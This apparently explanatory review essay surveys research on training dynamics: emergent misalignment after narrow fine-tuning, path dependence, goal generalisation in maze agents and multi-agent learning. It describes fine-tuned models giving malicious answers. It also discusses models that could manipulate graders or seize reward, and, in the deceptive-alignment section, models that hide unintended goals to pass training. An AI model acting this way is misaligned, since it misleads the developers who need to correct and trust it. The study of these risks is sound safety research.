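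Gradient descent follows the formula only loosely, but there is evidence that fine-tuning strengthens something already present in the model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a network's internal activity into many features. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model read pre-training text, then looked for features that became more active after fine-tuning on bad answers. One of these, which they call a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activity produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models' activity suppressed such answers.

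The type of bad answer made little difference. Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, money or car maintenance. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked how to make money quickly. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, when a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys much less about how to behave than 6,000 written examples do. Wang and colleagues take this result as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

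Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning undoes a model's safety training and exposes behaviour the training had suppressed. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It showed no general malice before fine-tuning on bad advice, but afterwards it showed about as much as the ordinary version did after fine-tuning. Losing safety training therefore can't fully explain the effect, although it could add to it in other models.

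### Variation between models and runs

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for emergent misalignment in 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, nearly always with two seeds. The models then completed 240 sentences on subjects such as power, deception and violence, and another language model rated each completion from 0 (misaligned) to 10 (aligned). The table lists the five models whose insecure-code version scored significantly lower than the secure-code version with at least one seed.

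| Model | Parameters | Drop in score, first seed | Drop in score, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the effect as consistent only in the first two models. In the other three, the seed seems to have affected how strong the effect was more than whether it occurred. All ten differences are in the same direction, and the Llama model narrowly missed significance with its first seed ($p=0.051$). This is what we would expect from a bias combined with chance variation. In the remaining seven models, the differences were mostly small, and some were positive and others negative. With its second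 seed, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored significantly higher after training on insecure code than on secure code, though only by 0.37 points.

Larger models tended to show a stronger effect. Across the 12 models and GPT-4o, the correlation with size was 0.67, but a few very large models account for most of it, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. Size alone doesn't determine the effect, since the two DeepSeek models have the same number of parameters and the one with less post-training was affected less.

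The misalignment usually appeared after the model had learned most of the task. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of each model during the roughly 40 steps of fine-tuning. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 percent of the coding task by step 8, but its alignment didn't drop significantly until later. In five of the seven combinations of model and seed that became significantly misaligned, stopping early would have left no significant misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of what the model had learned about the task, though the test could have missed a weaker effect.

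This timing seems to conflict with the idea that general malice is the easy solution, since models usually learn easy features first. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution easier to reach than the narrow one. The disposition may grow from the beginning but show up in the model's answers only once it is strong enough to compete with the model's usual behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic-persona feature could sometimes be used to identify a harmful training procedure before the model's answers revealed it, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The order also varied, and in two of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs truthfulness fell before the model had learned much of the task.

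Training settings affected how misaligned the model became, even when the data stayed the same. OpenAI's service doesn't give customers intermediate copies of a model, so Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the fine-tuning of GPT-4o at 3 percent of the default learning rate. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98 percent of the task performance. A lower rate also means less training overall, so it may work for the same reason as stopping early.

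Zhang and colleagues looked for a better-aligned solution at the same training loss. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and varied how the learning rate rose and fell during training. None of these schedules produced a clearly better-aligned model at an equal or lower loss, and misalignment generally increased as the loss fell. This is compatible with the success of early stopping, which accepts a slightly higher loss, but it suggests that changing the learning-rate schedule isn't enough to steer a model towards the narrow solution.

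### Sensitivity to the data

The choice of bad answers to train on can matter more than the model or the seed. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the insecure code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. The misalignment appeared after about 39 percent of training on average, and stopping early never removed it without losing more than a tenth of task performance. Giving reckless medical advice is already a way of harming people, so misalignment was much closer to what the objective rewarded than it was with insecure code.

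Seemingly irrelevant details of the training data can also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. The first stage made the model misaligned, as expected. About 40 examples of good advice seemed to reverse this, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the rapid reversal largely disappeared and the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They also found no internal change that reliably accompanied the change in behaviour.

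Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment but conclude that it is less robust than earlier work implied. Their results cast more doubt on claims about how easily it can be reversed than on the effect itself. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse it in GPT-4o, but the lengths of the answers may have affected that result, which needs checking before the figure is relied on. Measurements also vary with the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein recount that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions they had picked for being interesting, but only 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance.

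### What a developer could have predicted

Researchers were surprised to discover that a model trained to write insecure code could also make threats against humanity, and a developer who knew only the training task would have had little reason to expect it. Knowing the starting model would have helped. In Schreiber and Goldstein's results, all three open models above 200 billion parameters showed the effect with at least one seed, compared with two of the nine smaller ones. But the link with size comes from these 12 models, and nobody has tested it on new ones.

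Measurements of the starting model can also predict where the damage will appear. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity as it read each test question, before any harmful fine-tuning, and used this to predict how harmless its answers would be afterwards. The predictions explained between 20 and 50 percent of the variation between questions. The researchers had to fit their formula to the scores of models they had already fine-tuned, so the method can help identify the riskiest questions once a developer has some results, but it can't predict whether a particular run will go wrong.

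The most useful information for that comes from the training run. A developer who saves copies of the model every few steps can see misalignment as it develops, as long as the developer asks them about more than code. With a task such as medical advice, where the bad behaviour is hard to separate from the task, these tests would reveal the problem but not a good point to stop training.

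## When the order and history of training matter

Copies of a half-trained model help predict its final traits only if the traits they show survive the rest of training. Sometimes a network keeps what it learned first and builds on it, and sometimes later training erases that learning. Path dependence is the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. In *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) divide it into eight properties, which fall into three groups. They suspect, but do not prove, that the properties tend to occur together.

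Two of the properties concern variation between runs: how much the finished models differ when only the seed changes, and when two laboratories follow the same approach but implement the details differently. Two more concern whether runs end in a few distinct types or anywhere on a spectrum, and whether a run that has entered one type stays there. The other four concern whether early structure survives: whether developers can tell from a half-trained model what the finished one will be like, whether early interventions have lasting effects, whether circuits (the parts of a network that carry out particular computations) stay in use once the network has learned them, and whether a fixed standard such as simplicity is enough to predict the final model. If it isn't, a developer has to work through training stage by stage to make that prediction.

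### How early learning can persist

Once an agent has learned one way to solve a task, there may be no error left from which it could learn another. Suppose the earlier maze agent's weights, $w_1$ for the left door and $w_2$ for the window, both start at zero, and the first practice mazes have no windows. Training raises $w_1$ to 1. When the developer then adds a window beside the left door, that door already has the right score, so $w_2$ stays at zero.

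Now suppose the first mazes have only a middle door with a window beside it. Training raises $w_2$ to 1, and this time the later mazes leave $w_1$ at zero. Both agents finish their training in the same mazes with the same reward. But if the developer moves the window to the right-hand door, the first agent still goes left and the second goes right.

Early learning can also persist because training rarely leaves a low-loss basin once it has settled into one. The two maze agents, however, share a basin, since the weights halfway between theirs (0.5 and 0.5) also give zero loss. They keep their different habits only because nothing in the later mazes pushes them to change.

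Reinforcement learning adds another mechanism, because an agent never receives a reward for an action it doesn't try. In the first section's example, the right-hand door stayed shut for the first hundred mazes. Suppose the agent is the two-action learner from the section on chance, with a learning rate of 0.2, a reward of 0.5 for going left and no reward for trying the shut door. It starts out equally likely to go either way, but after a hundred mazes it goes right only about three times in 100,000. Each further exit on the left makes going right even less likely. If the developer now opens the right-hand door and gives it twice the reward of the left, the learner has only about a one-in-3,000 chance of ever trying it. Nearly every agent will therefore keep going left, even though the objective now favours the right-hand door.

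Alex Turner drew a broader conclusion from this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to the rewarded action. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. As it does this, the robot processes information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish. If the robot later learns about the button, it won't automatically want to press it, because training never reinforced a plan to do so. We therefore can't assume that an agent will pursue reward itself, even if seizing the button would produce the highest possible score.

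Turner's argument describes what happens by default, and it depends on which actions the agent tries. Many algorithms make agents act randomly now and then, so an agent may press the button during a long training run. The argument is also weaker for a language model that has already read about rewards and graders, since such a model may try to manipulate its grader without first discovering the idea by chance.

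### Maze agents with one goal or two

The best direct evidence on how earlier goals affect later ones comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained agents to reach objects in randomly generated 8×8 mazes. An agent saw an image of the maze, received 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for every other step. The 12 possible goals were crosses, pluses, diamonds and rings, each in black, red or blue.

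Brown and Young trained one agent on each of 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then copied each agent eight times and trained every copy for another 3 million steps on one of the eight red or black goals. The first analysis covered the 12 original agents and the 96 copies, 108 in all. Later they trained another 190 agents in mazes that could also contain a distractor, an object that had no effect on the reward, bringing the total to 298.

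To test the agents, Brown and Young placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, if either. They used 24 objects, some in a colour or shape that no goal had ever had. These make 276 possible pairs, and each agent had 100 attempts with each pair. The simplest training mazes had contained only one object, so the reward had never required the agent to prefer one object to another.

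The agents nevertheless had fairly consistent preferences. Brown and Young gave each object a score $V$ for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_A-V_B)}}.$$

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C, this formula requires it to prefer A to C. For each agent, the researchers fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. Across all agents, these predictions were correct in 89.7 percent of cases, excluding pairs where the agent had hardly any preference.

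Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects.

Agents trained on one goal and then another often kept preferences from the first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had strong preferences for blue objects and for diamonds, although neither feature had brought it any reward for 3 million steps. Brown and Young found the same pattern when they averaged over many two-stage agents and compared them with agents whose first goal had lacked the relevant feature.

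When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and limited how much it came to value the new one. An agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. It could already reach red crosses by heading for red things, so it had little need to learn about the shape. In such cases, reversing the two stages could change the final preferences considerably. When the goals had nothing in common, Brown and Young found no strong effect of order.

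Each sequence produced only one agent, so a comparison between two individual agents may partly reflect luck. The averages are more reliable because each combines many sequences. But every agent used the same kind of small image network and the same learning algorithm, so these results may not carry over to language models.

### Predicting preferences from a training history

Brown and Young also developed a method, latent policy gradients, that predicts an agent's preferences from the list of goals it trained on. It replaces the agent's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, and simulates how training would change them.

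An object's value in this model is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. The simulated agent chooses among the available objects, or reaches none of them, with probabilities that depend on these values. Training raises the goal's value to a level $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. Let $\phi$ be a list of ones and zeros that marks the goal's features, $w$ the hidden numbers, and $S$ a table of how strongly these numbers affect each feature. In a stage without distractors, full training changes $w$ to

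$$w' = w+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw}{\lVert S^{T}\phi\rVert^{2}}\,S^{T}\phi .$$

The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of its target, and the rest of the formula divides this shortfall among the features. Each stage therefore moves $w$ to the nearest point where the new goal has the target value.

In a simplified example, all features are equally easy to learn, all values start at zero and the target is 1. (These are not Brown and Young's fitted values.) Training on a red diamond gives 0.5 to red and 0.5 to diamonds. A red cross is then already worth 0.5 because it is red, so a second stage of training on red crosses adds only the remaining 0.5, with 0.25 going to red and 0.25 to crosses.

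| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The simplified model reproduces the main results of the experiment. Diamonds keep their value through the second stage, red becomes more valuable, and crosses gain less value than they would have without the first stage. Reversing the order swaps the values of diamonds and crosses. When the goals are a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features end with a value of 0.5 in either order, because learning about one goal doesn't affect the value of the other.

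The full model has 57 parameters, which Brown and Young fitted to the choices of all 298 agents together. It allows for some features being easier to learn than others. When the goal is a red cross, for instance, about two thirds of the fitted gain in value comes from the shape and one third from the colour. When the goal is a red diamond, slightly more than half comes from the colour.

To find out which parts of the history mattered, Brown and Young compared this model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last stage. The table gives each model's prediction error, measured as the divergence between predicted and actual choices (lower is better). For the right-hand column, they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and tested it on agents with two.

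| Information used | Error, all agents | Error on two-stage agents after fitting to single-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| All stages, in order | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| All stages, ignoring order | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| None (random guessing) | 0.368 | 0.378 |

Predictions get much worse when the model leaves out the first training stage, so an agent's current objective is not enough to predict its preferences. But those preferences depend mostly on which goals the agent has trained on, and ignoring the order of the goals hardly increases the error, except when the model predicts two-stage agents from single-stage ones. Brown and Young take this to mean that order effects are real but explain little of the variation, and that their model may not fully capture them.

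The predictions are far from perfect. The full model identified the preferred object 87.7 percent of the time, or 79.0 percent excluding attempts in which the agent reached neither object. Using a separate score for every object and every agent would give an error of 0.092, but that requires 7,152 numbers and observing each agent's choices. The full model's error was 0.153 for agents it had not been fitted to, almost as low as for those it had. Path dependence therefore doesn't have to make a trait unpredictable. A developer with a record of the earlier training stages may be able to predict preferences that the final objective does not determine.

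### Branching runs

Another way to study the effect of history is to copy a network partway through training and then train the copies separately. Frankle and colleagues (2020) trained two copies on data in different random orders. Copies made very early in training often ended in different basins, but those made after an initial period reliably ended in the same one.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made the test more precise by removing all randomness after the split. Both copies of the network received the same data in the same order, and the only difference was one small change to the weights of one copy. After training, the researchers measured the loss barrier between the two sets of weights, $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$:

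$$\max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

The loss barrier between two networks is the largest amount by which the loss of a blend of the two exceeds the average of their separate losses, weighted in the same proportions. A barrier well above zero means that the networks are in different basins.

Changing a single weight in an image classifier at the very start of training was enough to produce a barrier. Changes of the same size had much less effect just 0.5 percent of the way through training. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the starting weights produced any barrier. Larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable, but no combination that Kwok and colleagues tried removed the sensitivity at the start.

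Longer pre-training didn't always make a network more stable during fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the language model BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pre-training. On two of the tasks, the copy with the most pre-training was the easiest to push into a different basin. They saw something similar when they fine-tuned OLMo, a newer language model, on mathematics problems.

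Networks in different basins can have the same traits, because two networks that differ only in the order of their neurons compute the same thing but may still have a barrier between them. Kwok and colleagues tried to remove such differences by matching up the neurons, but the barriers remained. The networks' internal representations also differed, which suggests that the two copies had learned somewhat different functions.

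As mentioned earlier, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that McCoy and colleagues' word-matching and grammar-using BERT models occupy separate basins. A model's basin predicted its behaviour on sentences designed to expose the word-matching shortcut much better than the sharpness of its loss minimum did.

Juneja and colleagues then followed models during fine-tuning on another task, detecting duplicate questions. As training continued, some shortcut-using models near the edge of their group moved towards the other group, while those near the centre became more firmly part of their own. A developer could have predicted the final strategy of these central models early in training, and more training of the same kind would not have corrected it.

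Shortcuts can also survive a change of data. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) describes image classifiers that were trained on pictures with an added cue, such as a box, and then fine-tuned on pictures without it. According to the paper, models with no barrier between them behave identically on altered test images. If this holds, fine-tuning that leaves a model in its original basin probably hasn't removed its reliance on the cue. A high enough learning rate produced barriers, so a developer may need a stronger intervention than clean data alone. The rule can't be universal, because the two-weight maze agents have different habits and no barrier between them.

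### Many networks, one path

Other evidence suggests that most details of training hardly matter. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) trained 2,296 image classifiers with different architectures, sizes, training methods, settings and seeds. They saved each one at about 70 points during training, which gave them 151,407 models to compare.

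Mao and colleagues compared the probabilities that the models gave to ten possible labels for 50,000 training images, rather than the models' weights. Describing one model's predictions this way takes 450,000 numbers, yet a map with only three dimensions captured 76 percent of the "stress", a measure of how well such a map preserves the distances between models. Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths across this map, but the seed made little difference and the training method made only slightly more. Larger networks followed almost the same path as smaller ones of similar design but got further along it. Mao and colleagues think this may be because all the networks learn the same easy images first and the same hard ones last.

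Some networks first learned random labels, so that a picture of a dog might be labeled a ship, and then trained on the correct ones. Most of them came close to the usual path within about three passes through the data. They began learning the correct labels before they had forgotten all the wrong ones, and their misleading start made little difference in the end.

This result is compatible with the branching experiments because the two kinds of study measure different things. Two networks can have very different weights and still give nearly the same predictions for ordinary images. Mao and colleagues also tested their models on new images, but these were the same kind as the training images. Similarly, the two maze agents would look identical in any maze where the window is beside the left door. A map that captures 76 percent of the stress could easily miss a small difference in predictions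 that matters greatly in an unfamiliar situation.

Results may also depend on whether later training contradicts what the network learned earlier. A network trained on random labels makes large errors when the correct labels arrive, so gradient descent removes the influence of the random ones. Brown and Young's agents could keep their preference for blue diamonds in the second stage without lowering their score, because the mazes contained no blue diamonds. If this explanation is right, later training should correct early habits that lower the score and leave many others in place.

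Training history can also affect some aspects of the outcome and not others. *Same features, different encodings* compares steady learning on three simple tasks with grokking, in which a network suddenly learns to handle new examples long after it has fitted the training data. The networks learned the same features by both routes but encoded them differently, so the outcome looks path-dependent if one measures the encodings but not if one measures the features.

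### When the seeds agree but a small change matters

In the discussion of Hebbar and Hubinger's post, one commenter took the consistency of ordinary training runs as strong evidence against path dependence. Others objected that a result can be the same for nearly every seed and still change after a small deliberate intervention. Changing the seed tests only the kind of variation that the training recipe allows.

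The maze with the bright window from the previous section illustrates the objection. With small random starting weights, all but about one agent in 80,000 learned to follow the window. A developer who trained a thousand agents would probably see no exceptions and might conclude that the early stages of training didn't matter. But if the developer first trained the agents briefly in mazes without windows, $w_1$ would rise to about 1 before the window appeared, and practically every agent would go left, which almost none do when only the random seed varies.

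One participant in the discussion trained a network with a penalty on large weights for the first 100 steps, then removed the penalty. The network classified its data differently from one trained without the penalty, and the difference lasted for at least 5,000 further steps. This is a toy example, but agreement between seeds can't rule out this kind of change.

Part of the disagreement is about what "path dependence" means. Some people would reserve the term for cases where ordinary variation in a recipe changes the outcome. Hebbar and Hubinger's broader definition also includes sensitivity to early interventions, which the bright-window agents show strongly even though they vary little between seeds. Agreement between seeds is reassuring for a developer who repeats exactly the same recipe, but much less so for one who adds a new training stage or copies another company's recipe from an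 incomplete description.

### What this means for deceptive alignment

A deceptively aligned model has a goal that its developers didn't intend, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that training won't change its goal. It could score as well as a model with the intended goal. *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment*, a summary of an argument by Evan Hubinger, points out that we therefore can't tell how likely deceptive alignment is from a model's behaviour alone. We also need to know which of the high-scoring models training tends to produce.

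In a 2022 talk, Hubinger considered both possibilities. If path dependence is high, the order of events is crucial. A model may first acquire a rough substitute for the intended goal and later learn enough about the world to understand its own training. If the substitute is a long-term goal, the model then has a reason to score well in training, whatever that goal is. Its errors disappear, so training stops correcting the goal, much as the second maze agent stopped learning about the left door. But if training corrects the goal before the model understands its situation, the same process could protect a good goal.

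With low path dependence, the order of training makes no difference, and the result depends on which kind of high-scoring model the training process favours overall. Hubinger argued that almost any long-term goal can motivate deception, so a deceptive model can have a very simple goal, while an honest model must represent the intended one. This resembles the volume argument in the previous section. However, a deceptive model has to do extra reasoning about its training, so a bias towards fast computation would count against it. Hubinger concluded that deception was likely whether path dependence was high or low.

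Joe Carlsmith was less sure in *Scheming AIs* (2023), which treats arguments about the path of training separately from arguments about the finished model. He questioned whether gradient descent could produce deception in small steps, since a model with only part of the necessary goal or understanding may gain nothing from that part. Much also depends on whether long-term goals appear before or after the model understands its training. He estimated about a 25 percent chance of such scheming if developers use standard methods to train models that are goal-directed and sophisticated enough to scheme.

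None of the experiments in this section involved a deceptive model. They do suggest that a preference can survive training if it never lowers the score, and a successfully deceptive model's goal would be such a preference. Mao and colleagues' networks overcame random labels, but this is a poor comparison with deception because the labels caused errors that training could correct. Image classifiers and maze agents don't understand their own training, so the experiments can't show how likely a model is to become deceptive.

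The right precautions depend on how path-dependent training is. If path dependence is low, a model's early good behaviour is weak evidence about its final goals, because later training may replace the circuits responsible. However, laboratories that use slightly different recipes should get similar results, so they could learn from each other's failures. If path dependence is high, small differences between laboratories could matter, but early tests and corrections would have lasting value. Developers would need to check a model's goals before it understands that it is in training, since a deceptive model could pass any later test of its behaviour.

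## Agents that learn while interacting with one another

Most of the agents described so far trained alone, so their rewards did not depend on what other agents were learning. When agents train together, each one is part of the others' environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that an agent can treat the others as a fixed environment only while they are not learning. Once they learn, the best action for each agent can change from one update to the next, even though the reward rule stays the same.

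Suppose the developer repeatedly pairs up the maze agents at random. Each agent earns 4 points if both leave by the left door, 3 if both leave by the right door and nothing if they use different doors. When everyone goes left, no agent can gain by going right alone, and the same holds in reverse. Game theorists call such outcomes equilibria. The group could settle on either door, and the reward rule doesn't determine which.

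### The replicator equation

The standard tool for such problems is the replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of agents that use action $i$, $w_i(x)$ the average reward for that action given what everyone is doing, and $\bar w(x)$ the average reward in the whole group. Then

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=x_i\,\big(w_i(x)-\bar w(x)\big).$$

An action becomes more common when it earns more than average and rarer when it earns less. With two doors, the share $x$ of agents that go left changes at the rate $x(1-x)(w_L-w_R)$. This is the equation for a trait with advantage $s$ in a very large population, except that the advantage depends on how many agents already have the trait.

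The equation also describes individual learning, with $x$ as the probability that a learner goes left. Under Cross's rule, from the section on chance, the expected change in $x$ in one step is $a\,x(1-x)(w_L-w_R)$, where $a$ is the learning rate. This is a step of length $a$ along the replicator equation. In *Learning Through Reinforcement and Replicator Dynamics* (1997), the economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved that the learners' actual paths, not just their averages, approach the equation's path as $a$ goes to zero. The result holds over any fixed time $T$, during which the learners take $T/a$ steps.

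The replicator equation doesn't reliably predict where the learners end up. When two doors are equally good, the equation keeps an undecided learner undecided forever, but a real learner eventually settles on one door, as we saw earlier. If both doors pay 0.5 and the learning rate is $a=0.01$, the learner's indecision, $x(1-x)$, falls on average by only 2.5 percent over the first 1,000 steps, so the equation is a good approximation. After 100,000 steps it has fallen by 92 percent, and after a million almost none is left. A smaller learning rate keeps the equation accurate for longer, but at any given rate it becomes wrong if training lasts long enough.

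### A game with two conventions

In the game where pairs must leave together, a left-goer earns $4x$ on average and a right-goer earns $3(1-x)$. The replicator equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(7x-3).$$

The share of agents that go left rises to 100 percent if it starts above 3/7 (about 43 percent) and falls to zero if it starts below. This threshold separates the two basins of attraction, the sets of starting points that lead to each convention. In general, if the two conventions have payoffs $A$ and $B$ and a mismatch has a payoff of zero, the first convention spreads once its share exceeds $B/(A+B)$.

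Chance can put a finite group on the wrong side of this threshold at the start. Suppose every agent tosses a fair coin to choose its first door and the group then follows the equation. An infinite group would start with 50 percent of its agents on the left and always end up on the left. A group of twenty has a 25 percent chance of starting with eight or fewer agents on the left, in which case it ends up on the right. The chance of ending up on the right is 6.7 percent for 100 agents and about 3 in a million for 1,000.

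A group can also cross the threshold after it has settled. To calculate how often, suppose that in each round agents pick the door that would have given the higher reward in the previous round, except that each agent picks the other door by mistake 5 percent of the time. A group of twenty that goes right will switch if at least nine agents go left by mistake in the same round.

| Group size | Average wait before a group on the right switches | Average wait before a group on the left switches |
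|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16,000 rounds | 360,000 rounds |
| 20 | 5 million rounds | 47 billion rounds |

In the long run, the group of ten spends about 96 percent of its time on the left, and the group of twenty spends more than 99.9 percent. The mistakes therefore make it predictable where the agents will be in the very long run. But if a developer trains twenty agents for a million rounds, they will most likely still be where they first settled.

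The convention that lasts longest can earn agents less than another would. Suppose the right-hand door gives 3 points whatever the other agent does. Going left is now better only if more than three quarters of the agents do it. A group of twenty on the left will switch after about 3,000 rounds on average, while a group on the right will practically never switch back, even though everyone would earn more on the left. Economists call the right-hand door risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for an agent that thinks the others are equally likely to go either way. Garrido-Merchán lists the tendency of noisy, independent learners to end up at the risk-dominant outcome among the differences between game theory and single-agent learning.

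### How far a finite group strays

Mathematicians have put limits on how far a finite group is likely to depart from the path that an infinite one would follow. Park and Bezerra (2025), in *Robust Multi-Agent Decision-Making in Finite-Population Games*, quote a bound for $N$ agents that reconsider their choices at random times. Let $X^N(t)$ be the group's actual shares (smoothed between jumps), $x(t)$ the shares on the deterministic path, and $n$ the number of available actions. If $N$ is large enough,

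$$P\Big(\max_{0\le t\le T}\lVert X^N(t)-x(t)\rVert\ge\epsilon\Big)\le 2(n-1)\,e^{-\epsilon^2cN}.$$

The constant $c$ depends on the details of the game. It must also depend on the time $T$, because a group that makes mistakes will cross every threshold given enough time.

The bound on the chance of straying by more than $\epsilon$ shrinks exponentially as the group grows. If it is 10 percent for 100 agents with two actions, it is 0.5 percent for 200 agents and about 1 in 80,000 for 400. Halving $\epsilon$ requires four times as many agents to keep the same bound. In the two-door game, a group that starts with half its agents on the left is only 0.07 above the threshold. Starting with 90 percent on the left puts the group 0.47 above it, which makes the exponent more than 40 times as large. Group size therefore matters most when the agents start near a boundary.

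Park and Bezerra also simulated groups of 10, 20 and 40 agents that divided themselves among three tasks. Most agents had only second-hand estimates of how much work remained and acted on those estimates after a delay. Larger groups left less work undone, and their results varied less.

### Neural networks as learners

The bound compares a finite group with an infinite one that follows the same rules, but the replicator equation can also fail because the agents follow different rules. *An Agent-Centric Dynamical Systems Perspective on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rudd-Jones, Pérez-Ortiz and Musolesi, 2025) compares the equation with three kinds of learner in four two-player games, including one with the same payoffs as the two-door game. Two of the learners were simple ones that roughly followed the equation when their learning rates were small enough. One kept a table of estimated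 action values, and the other adjusted its action probabilities directly.

The third method, in which each agent trained its own neural network to estimate the values, did not always follow the replicator equation. In Matching Pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. The equation predicts that the players' habits will keep circling a fifty-fifty mix at a constant distance, but the agents' cycles grew wider. In Chicken, where each of two drivers wants the other to swerve, the agents drifted towards the uncooperative choice of not swerving.

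Rudd-Jones and colleagues attribute such differences to what the equation omits. It assumes an infinite population and leaves out exploration, in which an agent tries actions at random. It also leaves out bootstrapping, in which an agent learns from its own estimates of future reward, and a network's shared weights, through which an update to one value can alter the others.

Some of these details changed the kind of outcome as well as the speed of learning. In Matching Pennies, the networks settled down if exploration eventually stopped and kept cycling if a little remained. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, the equation leads to mutual betrayal, but networks that usually took the action that looked best and occasionally a random one ended at either of two fixed points. The reward stayed the same within each game, so a developer would also have needed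 to know the exploration schedule to predict the outcome. The researchers' methods describe what a group of learners did, but do not yet predict what a given algorithm will do.

### Agents that copy one another

*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (Jung, Asnacios and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated microrobots that learn by copying one another. Each of the 16,000 robots had an adjustable mobility, and the goal was an average velocity of 2 units. A robot kept a running memory of its own velocity and computed its reward from how close this memory was to the target. When two robots met, the one with the higher reward usually became the teacher, and the other copied the teacher's mobility and memory.

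The researchers used these rules to derive a replicator equation with an added term for mutation, much like the equation Borghi and colleagues derived for population-based training. The researchers' equation predicted that the average mobility would approach the correct value. The simulations closely matched this prediction when copying was slow compared with the time a memory takes to form.

At the fastest copying rate, the 16 simulated populations differed widely from one another, and their robots often split into two groups with different mobilities. Even after 5,000 units of time, the average had not properly reached the target. The theory suggests that a robot whose remembered velocity happens to match the target is likely to become a teacher whatever its mobility, so it can pass on a bad mobility along with the memory. The student then has a high reward that its own motion did not produce,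 and it may teach others before its memory reflects its actual velocity. This happened even with 16,000 robots.

In another version, the robots could also adjust how strongly they moved at random. Random movement fell almost to zero, although the reward depended only on the remembered velocity in one direction. It fell because fluctuations carried the robots' memories away from the target. The theory predicted this as well. Someone reading the reward rule could have predicted it too, but only by working out how random movement affects the memory.

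### Fast and slow learners

The prisoner's dilemma has many more equilibria when the same players meet repeatedly, since each can respond to what the other did before. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners that all played one another. A player that cooperated lowered its own payoff by 0.5 and raised its partner's by 1. A strategy consisted of two probabilities: reciprocity $p$, the chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated, and forgiveness $q$, the chance of cooperating after the partner defected. After each round of games, every learner changed its strategy in the direction that most improved its own payoff.

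Let $c$ be the cost of cooperating and $b$ the benefit to the partner. If a player cooperates a little more often, its partner's cooperation changes by $p-q$ times as much, where $p$ and $q$ belong to the partner. The extra cooperation therefore pays only if

$$b\,(p-q)>c,$$

which here means that $p-q$ must exceed one half. Against less responsive partners, it pays to cooperate less.

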